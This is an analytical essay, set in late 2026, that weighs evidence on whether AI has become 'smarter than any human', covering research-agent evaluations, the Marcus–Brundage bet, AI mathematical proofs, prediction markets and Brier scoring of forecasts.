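AI models still make foolish mistakes, but a mistake shows a human advantage only if people do better on the same task. In October 2026, before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated, including one in ten from ChatGPT, one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in three from Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

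These errors could stop someone from voting, but without a human score for comparison, they don't show that people are more reliable. A clerk in a county election office would almost certainly get fewer than one in three answers wrong, while a neighbour answering from memory might not. Musk compared AI with the best people, so the clerk is the fairer comparison. People therefore probably still have an advantage in giving election advice, but it hasn't been measured.

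In his September 2026 post, Marcus put reliability first among the things that smart people can usually do and machines can't. He wrote that people mostly don't "make stuff up" unless they choose to, are on drugs or have brain damage. He gave no error rates for people or machines.

### Work that is hard to mark

A choice of research direction is much harder to grade than code or mathematics, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

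METR included some tasks that call for judgment in its November 2026 tests. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. That result is harder to interpret, because the staff might have rejected most people's designs too. But METR employs specialists to design such tests, so some people can clearly do it. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

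Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) described a more demanding test, which they call a shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an AI agent six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing and web access, and told it to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The agent couldn't look up the original papers' findings, which were not yet online. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work.

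The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like those of the human authors but dismissed them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They got dozens of reviews from other AI systems, none of which recommended acceptance, and responded mainly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, though most researchers with a failing paper and money left would run another experiment.

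The comparison wasn't entirely fair. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. They had also spent months on their research, while the agents had six days. Bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, though, because the AI reviewers raised many of the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model and OpenAI's own agent software, and the new attempt failed in nearly all the same ways. But two papers are a tiny sample, and both companies whose models the study used have since released stronger ones.

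AI does much better at research when a program can measure the result. Kirgis and colleagues mention experiments in which agents beat human experts at making small language models more efficient to train.

### From passing a test to finishing a job

Software maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a program, often reject work that passes automatic tests. In March 2026 METR examined code changes that recent AI agents had made for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. They also reject plenty of human work, so this result is better evidence that the tests overstate AI's ability than that people write better code.

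*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports results that OpenAI published from its own laboratory. The company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, which runs a model after its training. OpenAI's researchers presumably succeed at more than a quarter of such tasks, since this work is their job.

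In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet that definition and still fail more than half of the tasks that take an afternoon. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. That is only weak evidence that they do it better than AI, because a company might want people to make those decisions even if a model could make them well.

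Clients in freelance and office projects often change the brief halfway through, but tests of AI seldom include this. METR (2026) pointed out in January that all the tasks in its main suite were self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects require collaboration. So a model with a long time horizon might still be unable to handle an architect's project from the first meeting to the last.

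People also improve at a job by doing it, and they probably still do this better than AI, though the evidence is thin. Someone three weeks into a job knows which colleague to ask and which spreadsheet not to trust. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing new memories, but that score is too old to describe the models of late 2026. In the newer shadow evaluations, agents drifted from explicit instructions about paper length, exploration time and how often to seek reviews. However, six days is too short to show how well agents learn over several weeks, and forgetting instructions is only one way of failing to learn.

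### Physical work

People seem furthest ahead of AI in physical work, which Musk probably didn't mean to include in his Davos forecast. The roboticist Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use came close to 1% of a person's productivity, and he put the rate of improvement at "not even 0.1 per year". If he meant 0.1 percentage points, a robot that started at 1% would need at least 990 years to catch up. That figure isn't a literal prediction, since new technologies rarely improve at a constant rate and Brooks was giving an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. But he did compare the robots with people, and even if his estimate of their productivity were several times too low, people would still be far ahead.

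Driving is an exception. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than humans. A car does one task on roads built for cars, whereas a household robot would have to handle whatever is in the kitchen. Being safer than people in general is also a lower standard than being better than the best driver.

### The ten tasks in the Marcus and Brundage bet

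Marcus and Brundage published their bet on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus then gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. The bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above about 91% (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Marcus and Brundage asked readers not to infer Marcus's own confidence from the odds.

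Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Ten completely separate systems would not count, though the rules allow some tailoring to each task. A panel acceptable to both men will judge the result and may take months to decide.

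The table's last column gives a judgement based on public results up to early December 2026. "Open" means those results don't settle the matter.

| Task, in brief | Intended level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Ordinary adult | Open |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Open |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts | Ordinary adult | Open |
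| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Partly shown |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Open |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Open |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-quality books, both fiction and non-fiction | The best people | Open |
| 8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays | The best people | Open |
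| 9. Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries that change a field | The best people | Arguable |
| 10. Translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check | The best people | Probably within reach |

For tasks 7 to 9, AI must work with little or no human involvement.

On 2 September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of these tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Later progress has undermined that judgement most on task 10, which Marcus and Brundage had narrowed after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The AI must now correctly translate all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics, and the papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or need limited extra reading. By December, AI had written Lean proofs of many research results, including the Riemann hypothesis. A system that can do that can probably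 translate other people's proofs too, though a single error in the 20 would mean failing the task.

The translation must also mean the same as the original. In November, Anthropic released a Lean-checked proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. The company acknowledged that only AI readers had checked whether the Lean statements matched the claims in its paper, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The judges of the bet would presumably want a person to check this as well.

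Task 9 depends on whether mathematics counts as science. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but Leech and colleagues rated at least three of OpenAI's October results at Fields Medal level, and Anthropic says its model found the core of a 3-SAT method with no human input. A panel could reasonably accept either. The physics results that VentureBeat describes are weaker candidates, because a physicist was closely involved in each. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked with GPT-6 Astra on a theory of quantum gravity that other physicists still dispute. Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy for Astra's work on the Standard Model of particle physics, and called the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

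AI has also made progress on task 4. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in its adapted setup. But the ARC-AGI-3 games are small puzzles, and "almost any new video game" would include fast action games in large three-dimensional worlds.

Two of the tasks are poor tests of whether people still outperform AI. Expert programmers rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug, so an AI that failed task 6 might still be better than they are. Task 3 is meant for ordinary adults, few of whom could write an obituary that The New York Times would print.

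The two literary tasks depend on taste. Marcus says the smartest people can write prize-worthy novels and machines can't, but he doesn't cite a comparison. In a fair one, readers wouldn't know which author was human. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations found the agents' papers dense and unclear, with no sense of what mattered. That is a bad sign for AI's non-fiction, but weak evidence about its novels. AI could fail both tasks and still write better than nearly everyone alive. Failing them would refute the claim that AI matches the best specialist in every field, but not the claim that it is smarter overall than any one person.

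A generous panel could count at most three successes in these results, in tasks 4, 9 and 10. "Approximately zero" therefore looks too low by one task and perhaps by three, but AI has not come close to demonstrating eight. If AI fails both literary tasks, Brundage needs it to succeed at all the others.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners published a declaration about AI in mathematics on 11 September 2026. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, as Howlett noted in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, posted the declaration on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), and more than 7,000 people had signed it within a week.

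The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but they object that a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that if AI companies produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, mathematicians will get true statements without the ideas that used to come with them.

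The Riemann proof is an example of what they were worried about. It has 17 million lines of Lean, and reading one line every second, without sleeping, would take 197 days. Alpöge's letter explained one of the main ideas, which gave people something to start from, but it was far from a full account.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He agrees with the declaration that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that human understanding has always been selective. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. Nguyen works for one of the companies in the race, but his examples don't depend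 on that.

M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, complains that universities rewarded people for producing papers long before AI companies joined in. He also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay bad at explaining them.

Doğan's question looked even better by the end of November. Within a week of Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and collaborators had a version of the Riemann proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. VentureBeat reported that readable explanations were starting to appear too. A simpler refutation of the exponential time hypothesis came about a month after the first ones. An unreadable proof need not stay unreadable for long. But a short Lean proof is still code, and people helped with this work, so it doesn't show that AI can do the explaining by itself.

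The medallists did not test whether people understand mathematics better than AI does. Researchers could test this by having mathematicians and AI models explain the same new proof to graduate students, then seeing which students could use its ideas on another problem. Without such a test, the declaration is an argument about what mathematics is for, and AI could be smarter than any mathematician even if the medallists are right.

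### Is the human lead shrinking?

In 2026, people's advantage over AI shrank or disappeared within months at some tasks, such as solving famous open mathematics problems and playing the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. In both cases, a computer could check whether the AI had succeeded.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like these and on open-ended ones. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to study how to make the trials faster, instead of ignoring the delay or treating it as permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor published an earlier version of this view in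 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

Their view of society doesn't conflict with Musk's forecast, because an AI could be smarter than any human for years before hospitals and law firms reorganised around it. The chasm does matter to the forecast. There is good evidence that it exists but weaker evidence that it is growing, because Kapoor and colleagues rely partly on the shadow evaluations, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run and which were done at only one point in time.

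Naam offers some independent support. He found that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could reliably complete inside the company grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also warned that the acceleration it had measured might not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. However, METR found that models are improving at hard-to-score work, which suggests that the human lead there may be shrinking too, though more slowly.

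People still had better research judgment than AI in November, and Brooks saw almost no progress in humanoid robots. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations regularly with newer models. If the original authors start accepting the agents' papers, that would be the clearest sign yet that AI is catching up on judgment too.

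## Has the forecast for the end of 2026 come true?

On 6 December 2026, the year had 25 days left. Whether Musk was already right depended on which of the four readings of "smarter than any human" he meant.

| Reading | State on 6 December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some AI beats every human in at least one demanding field | Come true | AI solves open mathematical problems faster, and in more areas, than anyone ever has |
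| 2. One AI system does better overall than any single person | Undecided | The answer depends on the weights, and nobody has published a suitable test of one system |
| 3. One AI system matches or beats the best specialist in every intellectual field | Not come true | Good researchers still have better judgment about which ideas to pursue |
| 4. The same, with physical work included | Not come true | Humanoid robots get far less done than people |

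Reading 2 is the closest to Musk's own words and the hardest to settle. People who give most weight to mathematics, programming and general knowledge could reasonably say that the best AI already surpasses every individual, because no one person comes close to it in all three. That argument would have been much weaker in January. Others could reasonably disagree if they care more about running a long project or learning a new job.

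Reading 2 also requires a single system, whereas several systems produced this year's best results. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) makes this point about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to formalize and check it. Astra's own results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, but Musk's comparison was with the best person.

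### Who says AI has overtaken people?

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) predicted that people would remember the proof as the moment they realised AI "had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". This is reading 1, applied to a field as broad as mathematics. It doesn't follow that AI has also overtaken people at easier work, because tasks that are easy for people can be hard for AI.

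On the same day, 27 November, VentureBeat wrote that a threshold had "clearly been crossed" but that the world was not yet in a "post-human Singularity", because people still set the research agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret what the machines produce. That description fits the Riemann proof better than the 3-SAT method, because Anthropic says Claude found the core of that method alone.

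Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, became much more confident during the autumn. On 4 September, Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, called GPT-6 Astra "Proto-AGI". In his view, it lacked robust human-level intelligence across the full range of real life and did not outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Twelve weeks later, Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, pointed to one week in which AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and took 22 minutes to name the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook. In the same week, Meta's chief AI officer published an essay warning that superintelligence was arriving. Bauschard's second argument is mostly about pace. Such a week is good evidence that AI is improving quickly, but it doesn't show that AI has gained the abilities he found missing in September.

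Even experts who expected very fast progress thought superintelligent AI would come in 2027 at the earliest. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on 19 November that they thought it might arrive "as soon as next year". The Riemann proof came out the next day, so some of them may since have changed their estimates.

### Do the AI companies say they have AGI?

No leading laboratory appears to have formally declared that it has AGI, although some executives have come close. At Astra's launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". In an interview he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went further, saying "AGI has arrived". AGI Society noted that neither man gave a definition or named a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. Both men also had a commercial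 interest, since Brockman was launching a product and Nvidia makes the chips that run it.

Bauschard distinguished Brockman's remarks from an official statement by OpenAI. He read them as a claim about history, like saying that the smartphone era began with the first smartphone, which lacked most of what phones can do today.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has a similar commercial interest but gives a different answer. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, a narrower range than he gave before. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. If AI has not yet reached that level, it cannot have beaten the best specialist in every field, so his answer counts against reading 3. It is compatible with reading 1 because a system can be the best in the world at mathematics and below human level at something else.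 VentureBeat reports that his colleague Shane Legg, who had kept the same timeline for nearly two decades, brought it forward on 25 November.

Hassabis and Brockman may disagree less about the technology than about what "AGI" means. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the term once appeared only in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted.

### Forecasting questions and prediction markets

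In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* describes a market on the exchange Kalshi that resolves to Yes if OpenAI announces by 31 December 2029 that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI as the only accepted source. In April 2026, traders put the chance of such an announcement at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

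*AI singularity props*, Mantic's copy of a play-money prediction market on Manifold, describes the market as tracking progress "amid Elon Musk's claim that 2026 is the year". In May, the market's traders gave OpenAI and Musk's xAI each a 14% chance of officially announcing AGI before 2027, and Google DeepMind a 12% chance.

These prices are about announcements of AGI. A company could announce AGI without having built it, to impress investors, or build it and keep quiet. People might also dispute whether Brockman's statement counts as an announcement. He is OpenAI's president, but he was speaking "personally", and a strict reader of Kalshi's rules would probably want a statement from the company.

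Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that a Kalshi employee decides such cases, and it gives examples of how much a bet's outcome can depend on the exact wording of the rules. In January 2026, American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president. People who had bet on an invasion at Kalshi's rival Polymarket still lost, because the rules defined an invasion as an offensive meant to establish control over territory. The meaning of "AGI" is far more open to dispute than that of "invasion".

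The AGI market prices may also be imprecise. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) points out that markets become more accurate as more people bet, and most people bet on other things. Sport made up 81% of Kalshi's trading volume in January, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Metaculus, a site where people forecast without betting money, has two long-running questions that depend on tests instead of announcements. The easier one is Anthony's (2020) *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The harder one is about "general AI", and Mantic's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces some of its terms. A single unified system must reliably pass a two-hour conversation, using text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to catch it out. It must also meet several other criteria. Because at least some people must be able to meet every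 criterion, the question is about matching capable people, which is a lower standard than Musk's.

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves the median for general AI from February, and Metaculus itself supplies the later figures.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
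| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| About June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | – | Metaculus |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

When Musk spoke at Davos, the median forecast for general AI was probably in the spring of 2033. By October at the latest, it had moved to a date about two and a half years earlier. The median forecast for weakly general AI moved to a date eight months later, then moved back, and ended only six weeks earlier than it began.

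Forecasters still thought Musk's dates unlikely. The middle half of their distribution for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036, so they gave it less than a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. In the same forecasts, the median gap between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI was 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives early 2030, though adding medians gives only a rough estimate. These figures predate the Riemann proof, and forecasters may well have moved their dates again since.

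Metaculus forecasters had considered a related question, whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release in 2025. That question resolved as no.

### Has Musk conceded a miss?

Musk does not appear to have said that his forecast for the end of 2026 failed. The closest he has come is giving later dates for bigger claims. In August he gave the end of 2027 for "anything digital", and in September he gave 2027 or 2028 for "all fields".

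If he meant reading 2 at Davos, neither statement is a concession, because the best all-rounder need not beat every specialist. The world champion decathlete, for example, would lose to a specialist in most of the ten events.

If Musk meant reading 3, his September statement is a retreat, because "maybe 2028" is later than his Davos deadline. But Mehta points out that "beat" is open to interpretation. Musk was replying to a post about the future of the sciences, so "all fields" may not have included law or fiction.

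His November post that superintelligence "has arrived" fits the first explanation better. If he meant it literally, he is unlikely to have meant that AI beat the best specialist in every field, because two months earlier he had said that could take until 2027 or 2028. The later dates look more like a different, harder target than an admission, but they make it difficult for him to claim success under reading 3 at the end of 2026.

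### How to score a forecast that says "might"

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 as missed. That was fair because he had said "probably", which commits a speaker to a chance above 50%, while "might" commits a speaker to very little.

One solution is to turn the word into a number and apply the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

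Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Crowds and the best individual forecasters typically average about 0.10 to 0.11, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026).

| What "might" meant | Score if the forecast fails | Score if it comes true |
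|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

If the forecast event doesn't happen, the penalty for saying 90% is nine times the penalty for saying 30%. The scoring rule also discourages exaggeration. If the true chance was 30%, a forecaster who said 30% would expect an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21, while one who said 90% would expect 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81, or 0.57.

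Musk said "might" and gave no number, so he can choose a low one afterwards. Few people would say "might" when they meant 90%, and 30% is a reasonable guess at what he meant. If he honestly meant 30%, a miss was the more likely result, so it would be weak evidence against him. He would also deserve little credit for a hit, since his Brier score would be 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

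"I would say no later than next year" is a much firmer commitment. If it meant 90%, and "might" meant 30%, his two dates would score as follows:

| When AI smarter than any human arrives | End of 2026, at 30% | End of 2027, at 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| During 2027 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Later or never | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

With these numbers, Musk would do best if the AI he described arrived in 2027, after the headline date of the end of 2026. Most of what he stands to lose depends on whether it arrives by 31 December 2027, which is still more than a year away.

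Someone needs to settle what Musk's forecast means before it is judged, or the same argument will break out again. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, raises this problem about the investor Nathan Benaich, whose annual State of AI Report ends its new list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Benaich grades his predictions each year, and he counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. When a prediction has several conditions, he requires all of them to come true. Under a similar rule, Musk's forecast would not count as correct if AI surpassed every human only in mathematics.

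Lee contrasts Benaich's prediction with the definition of AGI used by LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters. LEAP's definition requires AGI to outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. That is still an easier target than beating everyone at everything, but a judge could check whether an AI had met it.

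## Did other forecasters come closer?

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, shared a stage in Davos with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the same week Musk spoke. Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist asked both men whether they stood by their forecasts from a year earlier. Amodei had expected a model that could do everything a person can, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields, by 2026 or 2027. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he still didn't think his forecast would prove "that far off". He also guessed that models might be six to 12 months away from doing "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work from start to finish.

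Unlike Musk, Amodei explained how it would happen. Models that are good at programming and AI research help build the next models, which are better at both, so development keeps speeding up. He admitted that AI can't speed up some parts of this loop, such as chip manufacturing and training time.

Hassabis kept to a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade. He meant AI with every mental ability people have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists, and he called current systems "nowhere near" it, as Kahn reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026). He also gave a slightly later range of "five to 10 years", or 2031 to 2036. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence because they can't predict the consequences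 of actions in the real world. LeCun also had a commercial interest, since he had just founded a company that takes a different approach.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in June that Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was not at Davos, thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030, and noted that other AI billionaires gave earlier dates.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, publishes much more detailed forecasts. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the dates that two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, were forecasting in January 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers an April and May survey of AI researchers and other specialists.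 The institute also surveyed the public and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate forecasts.

| Forecaster | Target | Date or number | Comparable with Musk's target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI "smarter than any human" | Perhaps end of 2026; end of 2027 at the latest | – |
| Amodei | Nobel-laureate level in many fields | 2026 or 2027, or not much later | Roughly, though "many" fields is fewer than all |
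| Amodei | Most or all of a software engineer's work | July 2026 to January 2027 | No, it covers one profession |
| Hassabis | All human mental abilities, including the highest creativity | 50% by the end of the decade | Roughly, under reading 3 |
| LeCun | Human-level intelligence from language models | Never | No, he was ruling out a method |
| Altman | AI surpasses human intelligence | By 2030 | Unclear, since it could mean one person or everyone |
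| Kokotajlo | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Median of December 2030 | Yes, under reading 3 |
| Lifland | The same | Median of January 2035 | Yes, under reading 3 |
| Metaculus | "General AI" that passes a set of tests | Median of about spring 2033 | No, it only has to match capable people |
| Surveyed experts | Longest time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | No, it measures mostly software tasks |

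Only Amodei's dates are close to Musk's. No AI had clearly met any of the general targets by early December, so the later dates could still be right.

Amodei's forecast about software engineers has the earliest deadline, January 2027. In the autumn, OpenAI's agents still failed three quarters of complex tasks involving inference code, so it is very unlikely that AI will do "all" of engineers' work by then, and "most" is debatable. Kahn wrote that Amodei expected models to replace the work of all software developers within a year. That is firmer than the transcript, where Amodei says "I don't know" and "might". Reports also left out Musk's hedges.

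### Forecasts of mathematical proofs

Days before Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof on 20 November, the central estimate on Metaculus was still 2035, as Häggström noted in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). That was eight or nine years too late. The question, "When will the Riemann Hypothesis be resolved?", didn't mention AI, so a human proof would also have counted.

The Riemann estimate had been much later around July 2025, as recorded on a Metaculus page about another problem, *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021). The median of 65 forecasters was April 2044, more than 17 years too late, and the middle half of the forecast ran from June 2030 to February 2075. Mowshowitz says the estimate was still in the 2040s in July 2026. He thinks it is slightly unfair to treat these as live predictions, because many people enter a number on Metaculus and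 don't update it. He assumes the real expectation in November was earlier than 2035 but well after 2026.

Experts had no obvious advantage. According to Häggström, Terence Tao suggested 2050 about a month before the Metaculus estimate of 2035. At a dinner the evening before the announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. He didn't give a date, but replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, since AI had already proved a weaker version.

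Prediction markets were sceptical too, but their terms make them hard to score. In February, traders in Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put 75% on no proof, 20% on people and AI working together, 3% on AI alone and 1.7% on people alone. The market had only 16 traders. Its rules require publication in a prestigious journal, so Alpöge's proof did not settle it in November.

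In April, traders on Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* put the chance at 3%. Anthropic found the first proof, so the correct answer is "no" and the traders' Brier score is an almost perfect 0.0009. But anyone who read the 3% as the chance that any AI would find a proof would have been badly misled.

Claude did worse than the people on Metaculus. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%, and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Suppose the Metaculus median was right, with 8.6 years to go, and that a proof was equally likely to arrive on any day before which nobody had found one. The chance for a 40-day period is then:

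1 − 0.5^(40 days ÷ 3,139 days) ≈ 0.9%

So forecasters who were more than eight years too slow had still implied a chance about 18 times as high as Claude's.

Forecasters also underestimated how soon AI would solve other problems. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters answering *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) gave AI a 38% chance. Forecasters on a related question expected the next solution by anyone in September 2031, but OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes five years earlier.

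OpenAI had been cautious as well. In November 2025 it expected AI to be able to make small scientific discoveries by 2026, according to Business Today (2025). Ten months later it had solved a Millennium problem, and Altman said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that he had not expected to see this so soon. This counts against the theory that AI companies' forecasts err only in the direction that helps them raise money.

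After the Riemann proof, traders in real-money markets raised the chance of someone settling P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to over 50% in a week, according to a report Mowshowitz quotes. He thought 5% had been too low, but called the jump an overreaction.

### Forecasts of time horizons and benchmarks

Forecasters did much better when they had a trend to follow, such as the growth in METR's time horizons. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ d) in a year, so small differences in d soon lead to large differences in the predicted horizon.

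Traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* came closest to METR's November figure of 3.6 months. In March they gave a 70% chance to a doubling time under 4.5 months, and their median works out at about 3.9 months. The AI Futures Project cut its forecast from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecast | Made | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
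|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed experts (implied) | April to May 2026 | 7.1 months | 3.2-fold |
| AI Futures Project | Before April 2026 | 5.5 months | 4.5-fold |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | 4 to 4.5 months | 6.3-fold to 8-fold |
| Manifold traders | March 2026 | About 3.9 months | 8.4-fold |
| *METR's measurement* | *November 2026* | *3.6 months* | *10-fold* |

When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. That implies 1.18 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every 7.1 months. Superforecasters said 3.5 hours and the public said three, so expertise made little difference. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That was already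 most of the increase the experts had expected by the end of the year.

The comparison is rough, because one strong model can make a trend look steeper than it is and METR has since changed its tasks. But actual progress was faster than in every forecast in the table.

Forecasters did much better on time horizons than on the Riemann hypothesis, probably because METR publishes a number every few months that anyone can plot. Nobody had a similar measure of progress toward a proof. AI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October, but forecasters couldn't tell from that whether the rest would take six weeks or 20 years.

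Forecasters can also extrapolate from past benchmark scores, but by the time they agree, there may be little left to predict. In June, traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 98.9% chance that a model would reach 80% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath during the year. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The traders were right, but they deserve little credit for predicting this as late as June.

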